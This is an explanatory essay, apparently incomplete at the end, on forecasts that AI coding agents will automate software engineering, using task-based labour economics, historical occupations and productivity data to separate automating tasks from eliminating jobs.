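# Automating tasks versus automating jobs in forecasts of AI software engineering

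## What it means to automate a task, a job or a profession

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Since the early 2020s, AI systems built on large language models have taken over a growing part of that work, and company heads, economists and professional forecasters have published predictions of how far this will go. Many of the predictions concern coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little or no human input. Some predictions are about a single activity, such as writing code, while others are about the whole profession, and speakers and headline writers often switch between the two without noting the difference.

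In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of all code. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, presented this as a change that could kill thousands of jobs in software development, although Amodei had added that programmers would still have to set the conditions and goals. Economists who study automation are wary of inferring job losses from the automation of tasks. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, compared computer use and employment across US occupations since 1980. He warned that findings about tasks do not carry over to occupations in any simple way, so he built a model of the two together.

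### Tasks, jobs and occupations

An engineer at a company that sells booking software to dental clinics might meet two clinic managers on Monday to agree what should happen when a patient cancels late. The engineer writes the code for this on Tuesday and Wednesday morning, then spends Wednesday afternoon working on a bug that has been giving two patients the same slot. On Thursday the engineer reviews a colleague's change to the payment system, finds a mistake and sends it back. The new version goes out to the clinics on Friday, and the engineer is on call over the weekend in case it fails.

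A task is a unit of work with its own result, such as an agreed cancellation rule, a finished feature or a repaired bug. A job is the bundle of tasks and responsibilities that a company employs one worker to carry out. Being on call is part of the job even on weekends when the phone never rings. An occupation, or profession, is the set of all jobs of the same kind, as counted in official statistics.

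These definitions stay close to official usage. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, maintains a classification of occupations that countries use to make their employment figures comparable. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) does not define a task, but it defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar.

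Since similarity is a matter of degree, the borders between occupations are partly conventional. The ILO gives software developers the code 2512 and gives systems analysts, web developers and applications programmers separate codes. US statistics likewise separate programmers, who mainly turn decisions into code, from software engineers, who have wider duties. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out that programmer employment has been shrinking for a long time and that AI has only sped this up. So a forecaster who expects the end of "programmers" and another who expects more "software engineers" could both be right.

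Bessen argues that employers hire one person for a bundle of tasks, rather than one person per task, because the skills of an occupation are costly to learn and hard to split up. Firms therefore get more from a worker who performs several related tasks. For example, an engineer who was in Monday's meeting writes better code on Tuesday. When a machine takes over one task, the job therefore usually remains, but its contents change. This is partial automation, in which machines take over some of a job's tasks while people keep the rest. The economists Freund and Mann read the historical record similarly, with automation changing what workers did within their jobs long before it eliminated the jobs.

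Writing code has always been only part of a software engineer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which the share of working time that developers spent coding ranged from 9% to 61%, depending on the study. At some employers, that share has since fallen close to zero. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI systems, tells applicants that they will spend most of the week prompting coding agents and will write little code directly, because people are now too slow at it. The company warns that its work is unusual, but it is still hiring engineers even though their best-known task has largely been automated there.

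### Four senses of "automated"

A forecast that AI will "automate software engineering" can mean at least four things.

- The code sense: AI writes most of the code. Amodei's forecast of March 2025, which allowed three to six months for the figure of 90%, is of this kind.
- The capability sense: AI can do every task in the job to a professional standard. In January 2026 Amodei told an audience at Davos that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of engineers' work from end to end, as Rahul M (2026), in *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'*, reported.
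- The preference sense: employers would choose AI alone over people alone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of that group's forecasters, for the date when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
- The employment sense: few people still work in the occupation. In 2023 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the AI company Stability AI, predicted that there would be no programmers in five years, according to The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left*.

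Of the senses of automation, the share of code that AI writes has the loosest connection with employment. Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code by January 2026. Some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code and instead edited what the models produced. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) observe in *How to fully automate software engineering* that compilers, which translate programmers' text into instructions for the processor, already generate nearly all machine code. All three work at Mechanize, whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy, so they have no motive to play down the prospect of automation. They reserve "full automation" for the point at which technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise, which they call a far more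 ambitious goal than AI that can write code.

Automation in the capability sense is hard to verify because AI must be able to do "every task" to a "professional standard". An engineer can check a bug fix by running the program's tests. Erdil and colleagues say it is much harder to grade an AI agent on following a customer who has no full specification in mind, or on writing code that other people can maintain for years. Evidence for the capability sense therefore accumulates faster for tasks like Wednesday's bug than for tasks like Monday's meeting.

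Even a sound judgement of what machines can do is not enough to predict what will happen to employment. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning experts, examined 70 occupations and classed 37 of them as fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Three years later, Bessen noted, none of the 37 had been completely automated. Bessen left open whether the experts had misjudged what the machines could do or whether large economic and technical obstacles had prevented full automation. Three years is a short trial, but the distinction matters because forecasters need better tests of AI if the first explanation is right, and more knowledge of employers if the second is.

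The preference sense rests on a comparison that is easy to misread. Suppose that a company's engineers would deliver 100 features a year without AI, that AI would deliver 300 without engineers, and that the two together deliver 450. If the company had to give up one of them, it would give up the engineers. But it does not have to. With the AI in place, dismissing the engineers costs the company 150 features a year, and it will keep them for as long as those features are worth more than their salaries. Write V(A, H) for the value that AI and human engineers produce together. The preference sense requires only that

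V(A, 0) > V(0, H),

whereas dismissing everyone pays only if

V(A, H) − V(A, 0) < the engineers' total pay.

The first inequality can hold for years before the second does. This is not clear from the names for the milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls it "full automation of coding", which suggests the capability sense. In a later update, the AI Futures Project combines the two, describing a point where AIs alone can do the full range of tasks and a company would rather hire only AIs than only humans. That update also makes the forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude scenarios such as government intervention to slow AI down.

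Forecasts that use the employment sense differ in whose employment they cover. Christian Klein, chief executive of SAP, Europe's largest software company, said in June 2026 that there was a chance that nobody would be developing software inside SAP in three to four years. Klein added that the total number of employees need not fall, because SAP wants more data scientists, and product managers who can "vibe code", meaning that they have AI produce software from plain-language instructions (Human Resources Director, *All our human developers could be replaced by AI*, 2026). Klein's forecast covers one function in one firm, while Cherny's forecast of February 2026 was about a job title. In an interview cited by Fortune (2026), Cherny said that the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of the year and give way to "builder".

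If the builders do much the same work as the engineers did, they belong to the same occupation under the ILO's definition, even if their job title is different. If the work has changed enough to make a new occupation, official figures could show fewer software engineers even though the same people still work for the same employers. Cherny did expect the change to be painful for many, but the number of people with the title "software engineer" would fall whether they lost their jobs or were only given a new title.

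### Three occupations that disappeared

Bessen traced what had become of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010. (Popular accounts, such as the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017), round the number to 270.) Many had disappeared, but Bessen could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. According to Fox News, the tally also included 32 occupations lost to falling demand and five to technological obsolescence.

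Elevator operation was eventually automated in all of these senses. The job consisted mostly of one task, running the car, so little was left once a machine could do it. But the change was slow. Inventors had an automatic elevator by 1900, according to Fox News, but Americans did not grow comfortable riding in one for another five decades. Someone who predicted in 1900 that the technology would soon eliminate the job would have been right about the outcome but wrong about the date by half a century. The obstacle was passengers' discomfort, which a calculation of building owners' costs would have left out. Software may have less of this friction, since the people who use a program seldom know who or what wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe adoption in software engineering as exceptionally rapid and regulatory barriers as very few. The elevator's fifty-year delay is therefore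 not an estimate for coding agents, but it shows that the gap between automating a task and eliminating a job can be long.

Telegraph operators' jobs also disappeared, which fits the employment sense of automation, but the cause was falling demand for telegrams. Bessen defines automation as machines performing part or all of a task and so reducing the human labour it needs. Carriage makers lost their customers to the car, and telegraph operators lost theirs to the telephone and its successors, but these inventions did not perform the workers' tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor see a present-day parallel in Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's technical questions. Both laid off staff after AI reduced demand for their products, though AI had not taken over those employees' work. Engineers could lose work in the same way if, for instance,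 people asked an AI system directly for a result that they now buy an application to get. An observer who saw only the falling headcount would mistake this for automation of the engineers' work.

The third occupation is the human "computer". Until the middle of the twentieth century, this was the job title of people who did calculations by hand or with desk machines. They worked in observatories, in military laboratories that prepared firing tables, and at the American aeronautics agency that became NASA. In the 1950s and 1960s, electronic computers took over the arithmetic, which they did faster and with fewer errors. Employers stopped hiring people for it, so the occupation was completely automated. But the new machines had to be programmed, and some of the former human computers learned to do this. Dorothy Vaughan, who had supervised a group of them at NASA's Langley laboratory, learned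 the programming language Fortran and taught it to colleagues. A forecast in 1950 that machines would soon do all the tasks of a human computer would have been correct, but it would not have covered the growth of programming as a profession.

Bessen's count could not register the disappearance of human computers, because the 1950 census had no separate heading for them. Other narrow occupations may have disappeared within broad headings in the same way. A heading also survives as long as a fair number of people work under it, even if most of their colleagues have gone. Bessen mentions telephone operators and typesetters as occupations that shrank. The count is therefore strong evidence that technology seldom eliminates a major occupation, but rather weak evidence about how many people keep their jobs. Bessen accepted in 2016 that new forms of AI might break this pattern by automating whole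 jobs, but he thought this unlikely for more than a few occupations in the near future.

### The argument in four premises

The usual case for the end of the profession can now be written out in full.

- P1: AI will do nearly all the tasks that engineers now do.
- P2: No tasks, old or new, will remain that need people.
- P3: Employers will adopt AI as a substitute for engineers.
- P4: Demand for software will not grow enough to keep people employed.
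- Conclusion: The profession disappears by date T.

P1 and P2 look similar, and forecasters often confuse them. P1 covers tasks that could be listed today. P2 also covers the tasks left over after "nearly all" and any new tasks that the technology creates, such as programming in Vaughan's case. Supervising coding agents, which hardly anyone did in 2020, is one of these new tasks.

How P2 and P4 are related is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let Q be the quantity of software that the world buys in a year and h the hours of engineers' work that go into each unit of it. Total hours of engineering work are then

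N = h × Q.

If P2 and P3 are both true, h is zero, and N is zero however large Q becomes. Building more elevators, for example, creates no jobs for elevator operators. Demand affects employment only if P2 fails and h stays above zero. Suppose AI cuts h to a tenth of its old level. If demand doesn't change, nine in ten engineers are surplus. If demand grows tenfold, employment stays the same, and if it grows twentyfold, employment doubles. Bessen gives the example of weaving, where nineteenth-century machines removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. If hours of work are unchanged, output has to grow more than fiftyfold for that to happen. If the machines had removed the last 2% as well, no growth in output would have kept any weavers employed. Bessen therefore treats mostly automated and completely automated occupations as economically different in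 kind.

The four senses call on different parts of this argument.

| Sense | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Code | Only the part of P1 that concerns writing code |
| Capability | P1 alone, with "nearly all" read as "all" |
| Preference | Most of P1, and a willingness to substitute, which is weaker than P3 |
| Employment | P1 and P3, together with either P2 or a strong form of P4 |

P4 has to be strong in the last row because a modest shortfall in demand only makes a profession smaller. In the example above, with h at a tenth, one engineer in five would remain if demand doubled. That would not count as disappearance under Mostaque's "no programmers", but most other forecasts are vague about what would.

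A profession can be automated in the employment sense in two ways that don't depend on the argument. The first is obsolescence, which happened to telegraph operators and needs neither P1 nor P3. In the second, the tasks that still need people pass to a different occupation. Bessen recounts that when desktop publishing software arrived in the 1980s, graphic designers found it easier to set the pages themselves than to send drafts back and forth to a typesetter, and employment moved from typesetters to designers. Klein's product managers who vibe code would be a similar case. P2 would be false, since people would still be doing some of the work, but the software engineers would be gone. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this possibility and bet against it, because they think outsiders lack the skilled judgement to make good decisions and answer for them, and that no tool supplies it.

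Writing the argument out like this also shows where people disagree about AI. The essay *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) assumes that agents will take over the entire process of producing software, from writing code through review and testing to running it, which is more than many sceptics would grant under P1. It still forecasts that the profession will survive, because it holds that people will be needed to find out what customers want and that there is no upper limit to the amount of software the world could use. The essay concedes that a reader who rejects the claim about demand will probably think the profession doomed. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute more of the premises. They expect people to keep deciding what to build and answering for the result, even if the technical barriers fall, because societies can insist on it through law and shared norms. Better models alone would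 not remove this objection to P2 and P3, but a change in law or custom could.

Erdil and colleagues accept that AI will eventually do all the engineers' tasks, and they disagree with Mostaque mainly about T. The conclusion cannot come true until every premise it needs comes true, so T can be no earlier than the date when the slowest one does, however fast the others progress. They expect software engineering to be among the first white-collar jobs in which AI takes over many tasks, but among the last that it takes over entirely. By then, they think, AI will probably already be doing a large share of the office work in the rest of the economy.

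## The task-based model of automation

By the end of the 1990s, economists had plenty of evidence that firms and industries with more computers also employed more graduates. The usual explanation was that new technology favours skilled workers, but critics complained that this only restated the correlation. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) investigated what computers do that makes educated workers more valuable. They described work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could perform.

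They called a task routine if a machine can carry it out by following explicit, programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine in this sense. Driving through city traffic was not, and neither was reading the handwriting on a cheque, because nobody understood how people do these things well enough to write down the rules. Their model of production fits on one line:

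Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R and L_N are routine and non-routine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The model adds routine labour and computer capital, so either can replace the other. Non-routine labour multiplies the result, so an hour of it becomes more productive as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them.

US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the task-based model well. From the 1970s, people spent less of their work on routine tasks and more on analysis and dealing with others, and the shift was concentrated in the industries computerising fastest. Autor and colleagues estimated that their model explained 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within the same occupations, which would not appear in counts of job titles.

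Writing software was non-routine by this definition, since programmers supplied the rules that machines followed. However, *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that modern AI learns unwritten rules from examples, so nobody has to state them first. The line between routine and non-routine tasks therefore no longer marks the limit of what machines can do, and a model for coding agents cannot rely on it.

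### Three effects of automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, supply such a model. They treat output Y as the combined result of a continuum of tasks. Each task x has a place on a line of length one, which runs from M − 1 to M, and the tasks at which people are best relative to machines lie at the upper end. If y(x) is the amount of task x that gets done, then

Y = [ ∫ y(x)^((σ − 1)/σ) dx ]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

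with the integral running from M − 1 to M. The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

Somewhere on the line is a threshold, I. Only people can do the tasks above it, while people or machines can do those below it. A worker who earns W and completes γ(x) units of a task costs W/γ(x) per unit. A machine that rents for R and completes η(x) units costs R/η(x). Firms use the machine for a task if

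x ≤ I and R/η(x) < W/γ(x).

Acemoglu and Restrepo define automation as a rise in I, the threshold up to which machines can do tasks. If machines aren't cheaper than people for tasks near that threshold, a rise in I changes nothing, because firms keep using people. For example, a coding agent might be able to do a task but still cost more than an engineer once the company has paid to correct its mistakes, so the engineer keeps the task.

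The effects on workers are easiest to see when σ equals 1, because every task then takes the same fixed share of spending. People do the tasks from I to M, so labour's share of income is M − I. With L workers, their total pay is

W × L = (M − I) × Y.

The equation contains three effects:

- Displacement effect: when I rises, M − I shrinks, and workers receive a smaller share of output.
- Productivity effect: machines do the newly automated tasks more cheaply, so Y rises, and with it the demand for the tasks that people still do.
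- Reinstatement effect: when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, M rises, and workers' share grows again.

Suppose M is 1 and I rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Labour's share falls from 60% to 55%, and total pay falls too unless output grows by more than 9%. If M then rises to 1.05, the share returns to 60%.

Whether output grows enough depends on how much cheaper the machine is. With σ at 1 and the numbers of workers and machines held fixed, Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the wage becomes

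d ln W / dI = ln[ (W/γ(I)) ÷ (R/η(I)) ] − 1/(M − I).

The logarithm is the productivity effect, which depends only on the ratio of a person's cost to a machine's at the newly automatable task. The last term is the displacement effect. When labour's share is 60%, wages rise only if the machine does the task for less than about a fifth of what a person costs. When the share is 40%, the machine must cost less than about a twelfth as much as a person. The required cost advantage grows as labour's share falls because each newly automated task is a larger part of the work people have left. Over time, the required advantage should be somewhat smaller than these figures imply, since automation makes machines more profitable to own and investors respond by building more.

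Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the greatest threat to workers comes from "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but save them little. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) gives the example of automated customer service, which displaced many employees without much gain in productivity. Improving a machine at a task it already does displaces nobody and always raises the demand for labour. At a company where agents already write all the code, an agent that writes better code would therefore make the engineers' other work more valuable. An agent that could also settle the requirements with a customer would displace the engineers from that task too.

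In these terms, the first of the four premises about software engineering, P1, is the prediction that I comes close to M, and P2 is the prediction that I reaches M without new tasks raising M. P3 is that the cost condition holds for the tasks concerned, and P4 is that software output grows too little to offset the displacement. A better benchmark score is evidence only about I and possibly η.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the size of the effects in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs could not explain, counting declines as automation and increases as new tasks. The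 figures would therefore include any other influences on the labour share, such as weaker competition between firms. Still, the estimates give little support to the idea that new tasks always arrive fast enough to replace the old ones.

New tasks can also arise outside the occupation that lost the old ones. When American farms mechanised, labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Demand for labour in the whole economy still rose, because industry was expanding and used more labour. This was good for workers in general, but a forecast of the number of farm workers would have had to exclude those industrial jobs. Programming has so far benefited from this process, and Acemoglu and Restrepo list it among the new tasks that computers created.

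### An example with 100 engineers

Suppose a software company employs 100 engineers, who each work 40 hours a week. They ship 100 features a week, so each feature takes 40 hours of engineering time. Their work consists of five tasks, and coding agents then take over two of them.

| Task | Hours per feature before | Hours per feature after |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing requirements | 6 | 6 |
| Designing the system | 6 | 6 |
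| Writing code | 12 | 0 |
| Testing and fixing bugs | 8 | 0 |
| Reviewing changes and running the live system | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

If the company still wants only 100 features a week, nothing offsets the displacement effect, and the company needs 2,000 hours of work, or 50 engineers.

The company could instead keep all 100 engineers, move the freed hours to the three remaining tasks, and ship 200 features a week. This works only if customers want twice as many features and engineers who used to spend most of the day on code can agree on requirements and design systems.

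Now suppose that engineers also have to instruct the agents and check their work, a new task that takes 10 hours per feature. Each feature now needs 30 hours of engineers' time, so the company needs 75 engineers for the original output. If it keeps all 100, it can ship about 133 features.

| Case | Hours per feature | Features per week | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 40 | 100 | 100 |
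| Output fixed | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Hours redeployed | 20 | 200 | 100 |
| New task, output fixed | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| New task, hours redeployed | 30 | 133 | 100 |

The price of the agents matters as well. At $100 an hour, a feature cost $4,000 in engineers' time before the agents were introduced. Ignoring the new task, if the agents cost $1,800 for the 20 hours of work they take over, the feature costs $3,800, only 5% less. If they cost $200, the feature costs $2,200, or 45% less. The engineers lose 20 hours per feature either way, but only the cheaper agents give customers much reason to buy more features. How much more they would buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

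### Exposure scores and their record

In every version of this example, the agents can do half of the engineers' original work. The engineers' exposure, meaning the share of their tasks that a technology could do or speed up, is therefore the same whether the company ends up with 50 engineers or 100. Exposure roughly measures I, and a forecast of employment also needs the other quantities.

The best-known study of this kind, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), put 47% of US employment at risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne trained a statistical classifier on 70 occupations that they and their experts had labelled, using descriptions of each occupation's work from O\*NET, an online database developed for the US Department of Labor. The classifier gave a probability of computerisation for 702 occupations. They meant to judge occupations by what the technology could do,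 and wrote that they could not capture all of the many factors that drive decisions to automate.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept much of this approach but dropped the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. They used an international survey that asked individual workers about their tasks. Many people in "high-risk" occupations did things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. A clerk who spends half the week with clients has the same job title as one who only enters data, so a score for the whole occupation rates them the same. With this change, the estimated share of US jobs at risk fell from 47% to 9%. The average for 21 countries was also 9%, with Korea at 6% and Austria at 12%.

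The two figures concern the same country and nearly the same technology, so most of the gap between them comes from the method. *Behind the headline number* objects mainly to how subjectively the experts labelled whole occupations as fully automatable. Frey still stood by the work seven years after it appeared, telling the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

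Arntz and colleagues warn against reading even their own lower figure as a forecast of job losses. Firms adopt new technology slowly because of economic, legal and social obstacles. When it arrives, workers can switch to other tasks, and the technology can create jobs by adding demand for the new machines and making firms more competitive. All three reasons apply equally to newer scores for language models. In the best-known of these, Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by whether a language model could greatly reduce the time they take. A task can qualify even if a person still has to do part of it, so a job with a high score could end up employing fewer people, the same number or more.

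Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate is hard to judge against the record since 2013. ITIF, a US technology policy institute, pointed out in *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) that the US economy had added 16 million jobs in nine years and that unemployment was at 3.7%. These figures rule out mass unemployment over the period, but they don't show how the occupations with the highest scores fared, since growth elsewhere could have hidden their losses. Frey and Osborne also gave a timeframe of "perhaps a decade or two", which runs until about 2033. And because they estimated which jobs machines could do, one could accept every employment figure since then and still defend the 47%. Since employment data cannot contradict the estimate, it is of limited use to someone deciding whether to become an engineer.

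### Expert and inexpert tasks

Another weakness of exposure scores is that employment and wages can move in opposite directions in two highly exposed occupations. In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a great deal of routine work that computers would soon take over. Autor and Thompson (2025) followed the two occupations until 2018 in *Expertise*. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

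Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers automated. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the harder work of solving problems in the accounts. Fewer people could do what remained, so those who could were paid more. Inventory clerks lost the calculations that had required training and were left with counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. More people could do the job, which pushed wages down.

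The formal model requires every worker in an occupation to be able to do all of its remaining tasks, an assumption that Acemoglu and Restrepo do not make. The hardest task therefore acts as a barrier to entry. Automating that task removes the barrier, while automating easier tasks leaves it in place and gives workers more time for the hard one. Lecture slides from MIT Economics (2026) work through both cases for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks.

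| | Expert tasks automated | Inexpert tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Up | Up |
| Average expertise of the remaining work | Down | Up |
| Employment | Up | Flat or down |
| Wages | Flat or down | Up |
| Historical example | Inventory clerks | Accounting clerks |

Autor and Thompson found that, across 303 US occupations, wages rose and employment fell relative to the rest of the economy where the required expertise rose. The reverse happened where it declined. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations growing when they gained tasks and shrinking when they lost them.

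There are two reasons for caution. Autor and Thompson count a task as expert if its description uses rare, specialised words. This measure would probably underrate finding out what a clinic manager really wants from a booking system, which can be described in common words. They also concede that the number of accounting clerks could plausibly have fallen mainly because the clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them, rather than because qualified people were scarce. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output is elastic.

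The theory predicts different effects for senior and junior programmers. In their 2026 essay, Autor and Thompson argue that AI takes over the inexpert part of a senior engineer's work, such as standard code, looking up syntax and routine debugging. Senior engineers can then concentrate on architecture and design, and their wages will probably rise. For a junior engineer, writing working code was the expert task. Autor and Thompson therefore expect entry-level wages to fall, while employment may grow as people enter the field who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

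The task-based model helps to identify where Klein disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. Klein expects product managers at SAP to produce software by vibe coding, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that outsiders can take over engineers' work. If outsiders were excluded because they couldn't write code, AI now lets Klein's product managers do the work. If they were excluded because they lacked the judgement to design a system and be accountable for it, automating the code doesn't remove that barrier, and it raises the pay of people who have that judgement. The same AI could have both effects at different levels of the occupation, and a single forecast for "programmers" would average them.

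It also creates a training problem that neither group can solve alone. Senior engineers learned their judgement as juniors, and firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere. Autor and Thompson expect arrangements like medical residencies and flight simulators to appear if experienced workers are valuable enough, but they do not say how long that would take.

### Limits of the model

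Acemoglu and Restrepo's model treats tasks as separable, so a firm can automate one task without making its workers worse at the others. This assumption is doubtful for an engineer who understands a system because they wrote it. Autor and Thompson partly correct this by bundling tasks into occupations. They give the example of travel expenses, which professionals usually have to claim themselves because only the traveller knows why the money was spent. But they do not model why tasks belong together, so their theory cannot predict when the tasks in a bundle will be separated.

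Another difficulty is that researchers take their lists of tasks from surveys, which go out of date. The Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O\*NET, was last revised in 1991. Frey and Osborne used the 2010 version of O\*NET. US statistical agencies did not recognise the job of data scientist until 2018, when many people were already doing it. A list drawn up before coding agents existed has no entry for supervising them. Researchers who score such a list can measure increases in I but have to hold M fixed, so they will tend to overstate how much of the job is disappearing. This bias may not last, because if agents learn to supervise other agents, the new task will also be exposed to automation.

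The model allows the automation threshold I to reach the last task, M. If it does and machines are cheaper than workers, labour's share, M − I, is zero, and growth in output cannot help workers, as with the elevator operators. Acemoglu and Restrepo get their more hopeful results by assuming that people will have an advantage in new tasks. This was true of factory work and programming, but it is an assumption about technology and cannot be derived from economic theory.

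Autor and Thompson take seriously the possibility that AI will make human workers unnecessary. They note that in chess and Go, teams of a person and a computer briefly outperformed either alone, until computers improved so much that the person was no longer useful. They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

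## What remains when AI writes the code

P2 is the premise that no tasks, old or new, will still need people. At some companies, coding agents already write nearly all the code, so whether P2 is true now depends on how much of an engineer's job is not writing code and whether AI will take over that work too.

### How engineers spent their time before coding agents

*Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft. Over four months, the developers had reported how they spent their working days, according to a summary by DX, a company that studies developer productivity. The range quoted earlier, 9% to 61% of working time spent coding, comes from the paper's review of previous studies. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Russo, Hanel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 192 engineers at many companies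 about the same activities in April 2020. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed another 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024.

| Activity | Microsoft, 2019 | Many companies, 2020 | Microsoft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Meetings | 15% | 8% | 12% (with other communication) |
| Fixing bugs | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Testing | 8% | 11% | Not among the largest |
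| Code review | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Specification or design | 3% | 5% | 6% |

Coding took up less than a fifth of the average engineer's time in all three surveys. The drop from 17% to 11% at Microsoft may not be a real decline, because the 2024 survey used a different list of activities. It also had a response rate of only 8% and took place while the company was making a special effort on security. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon Web Services, which sells AI tools to developers, gave a similar figure of about one hour of coding a day.

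Much of the spread between 9% and 61% probably comes from differences in what researchers count as coding. In the 2019 figures, coding alone is 17%, but coding, bug fixing and testing together are 39%, and coding agents now do all three. The 3% for specification is probably too low, since meetings are where engineers and customers agree on much of what to build. Meyer and colleagues found that developers considered meetings unproductive only while they were writing software, and that meetings were common and constructive during planning, specification and release.

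### A ceiling on the gain

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run on several processors at once. The same arithmetic applies to an engineer's week. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − p) hours for the part that AI doesn't touch and p/s hours for the part that it does. Output per hour is therefore multiplied by

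speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

With p at 0.4 and s at 10, output rises 1.56-fold. Even if AI did its share instantly, output would rise only 1.67-fold, because the engineer would still have to do the other 60% of the work.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (lowest estimate for coding) | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 17% (coding at Microsoft, 2019) | 1.18 | 1.20 |
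| 40% (roughly coding, bug fixing and testing) | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 61% (highest estimate for coding) | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

The company with 100 engineers in the previous section could double its output because p was 0.5 and the agents took none of the engineers' time. When instructing and checking the agents took a quarter of the original hours, output rose by only a third.

The share p has to be a share of hours, which can differ a lot from a share of cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a high success rate on routine cases in automated reviews doesn't show whether the remaining cases take longer than average. Suppose agents handle 90 of every 100 code reviews without help. If the other ten are the hardest and used to take 40% of reviewers' time, the agents have saved 60% of the hours, and reviewers can speed up at most 2.5-fold rather than tenfold.

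### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the extent to which faster coding leads to more finished software. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting software projects, and three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code running on a developer's own machine, write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work alone and submit a finished change.

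Developers tend to adopt a new tool when they are already busy, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They compared output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with each developer's own earlier average. As a check, they ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect.

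The table gives the factor by which output grew at each stage. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the main version, and a release is a numbered version for users.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
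| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

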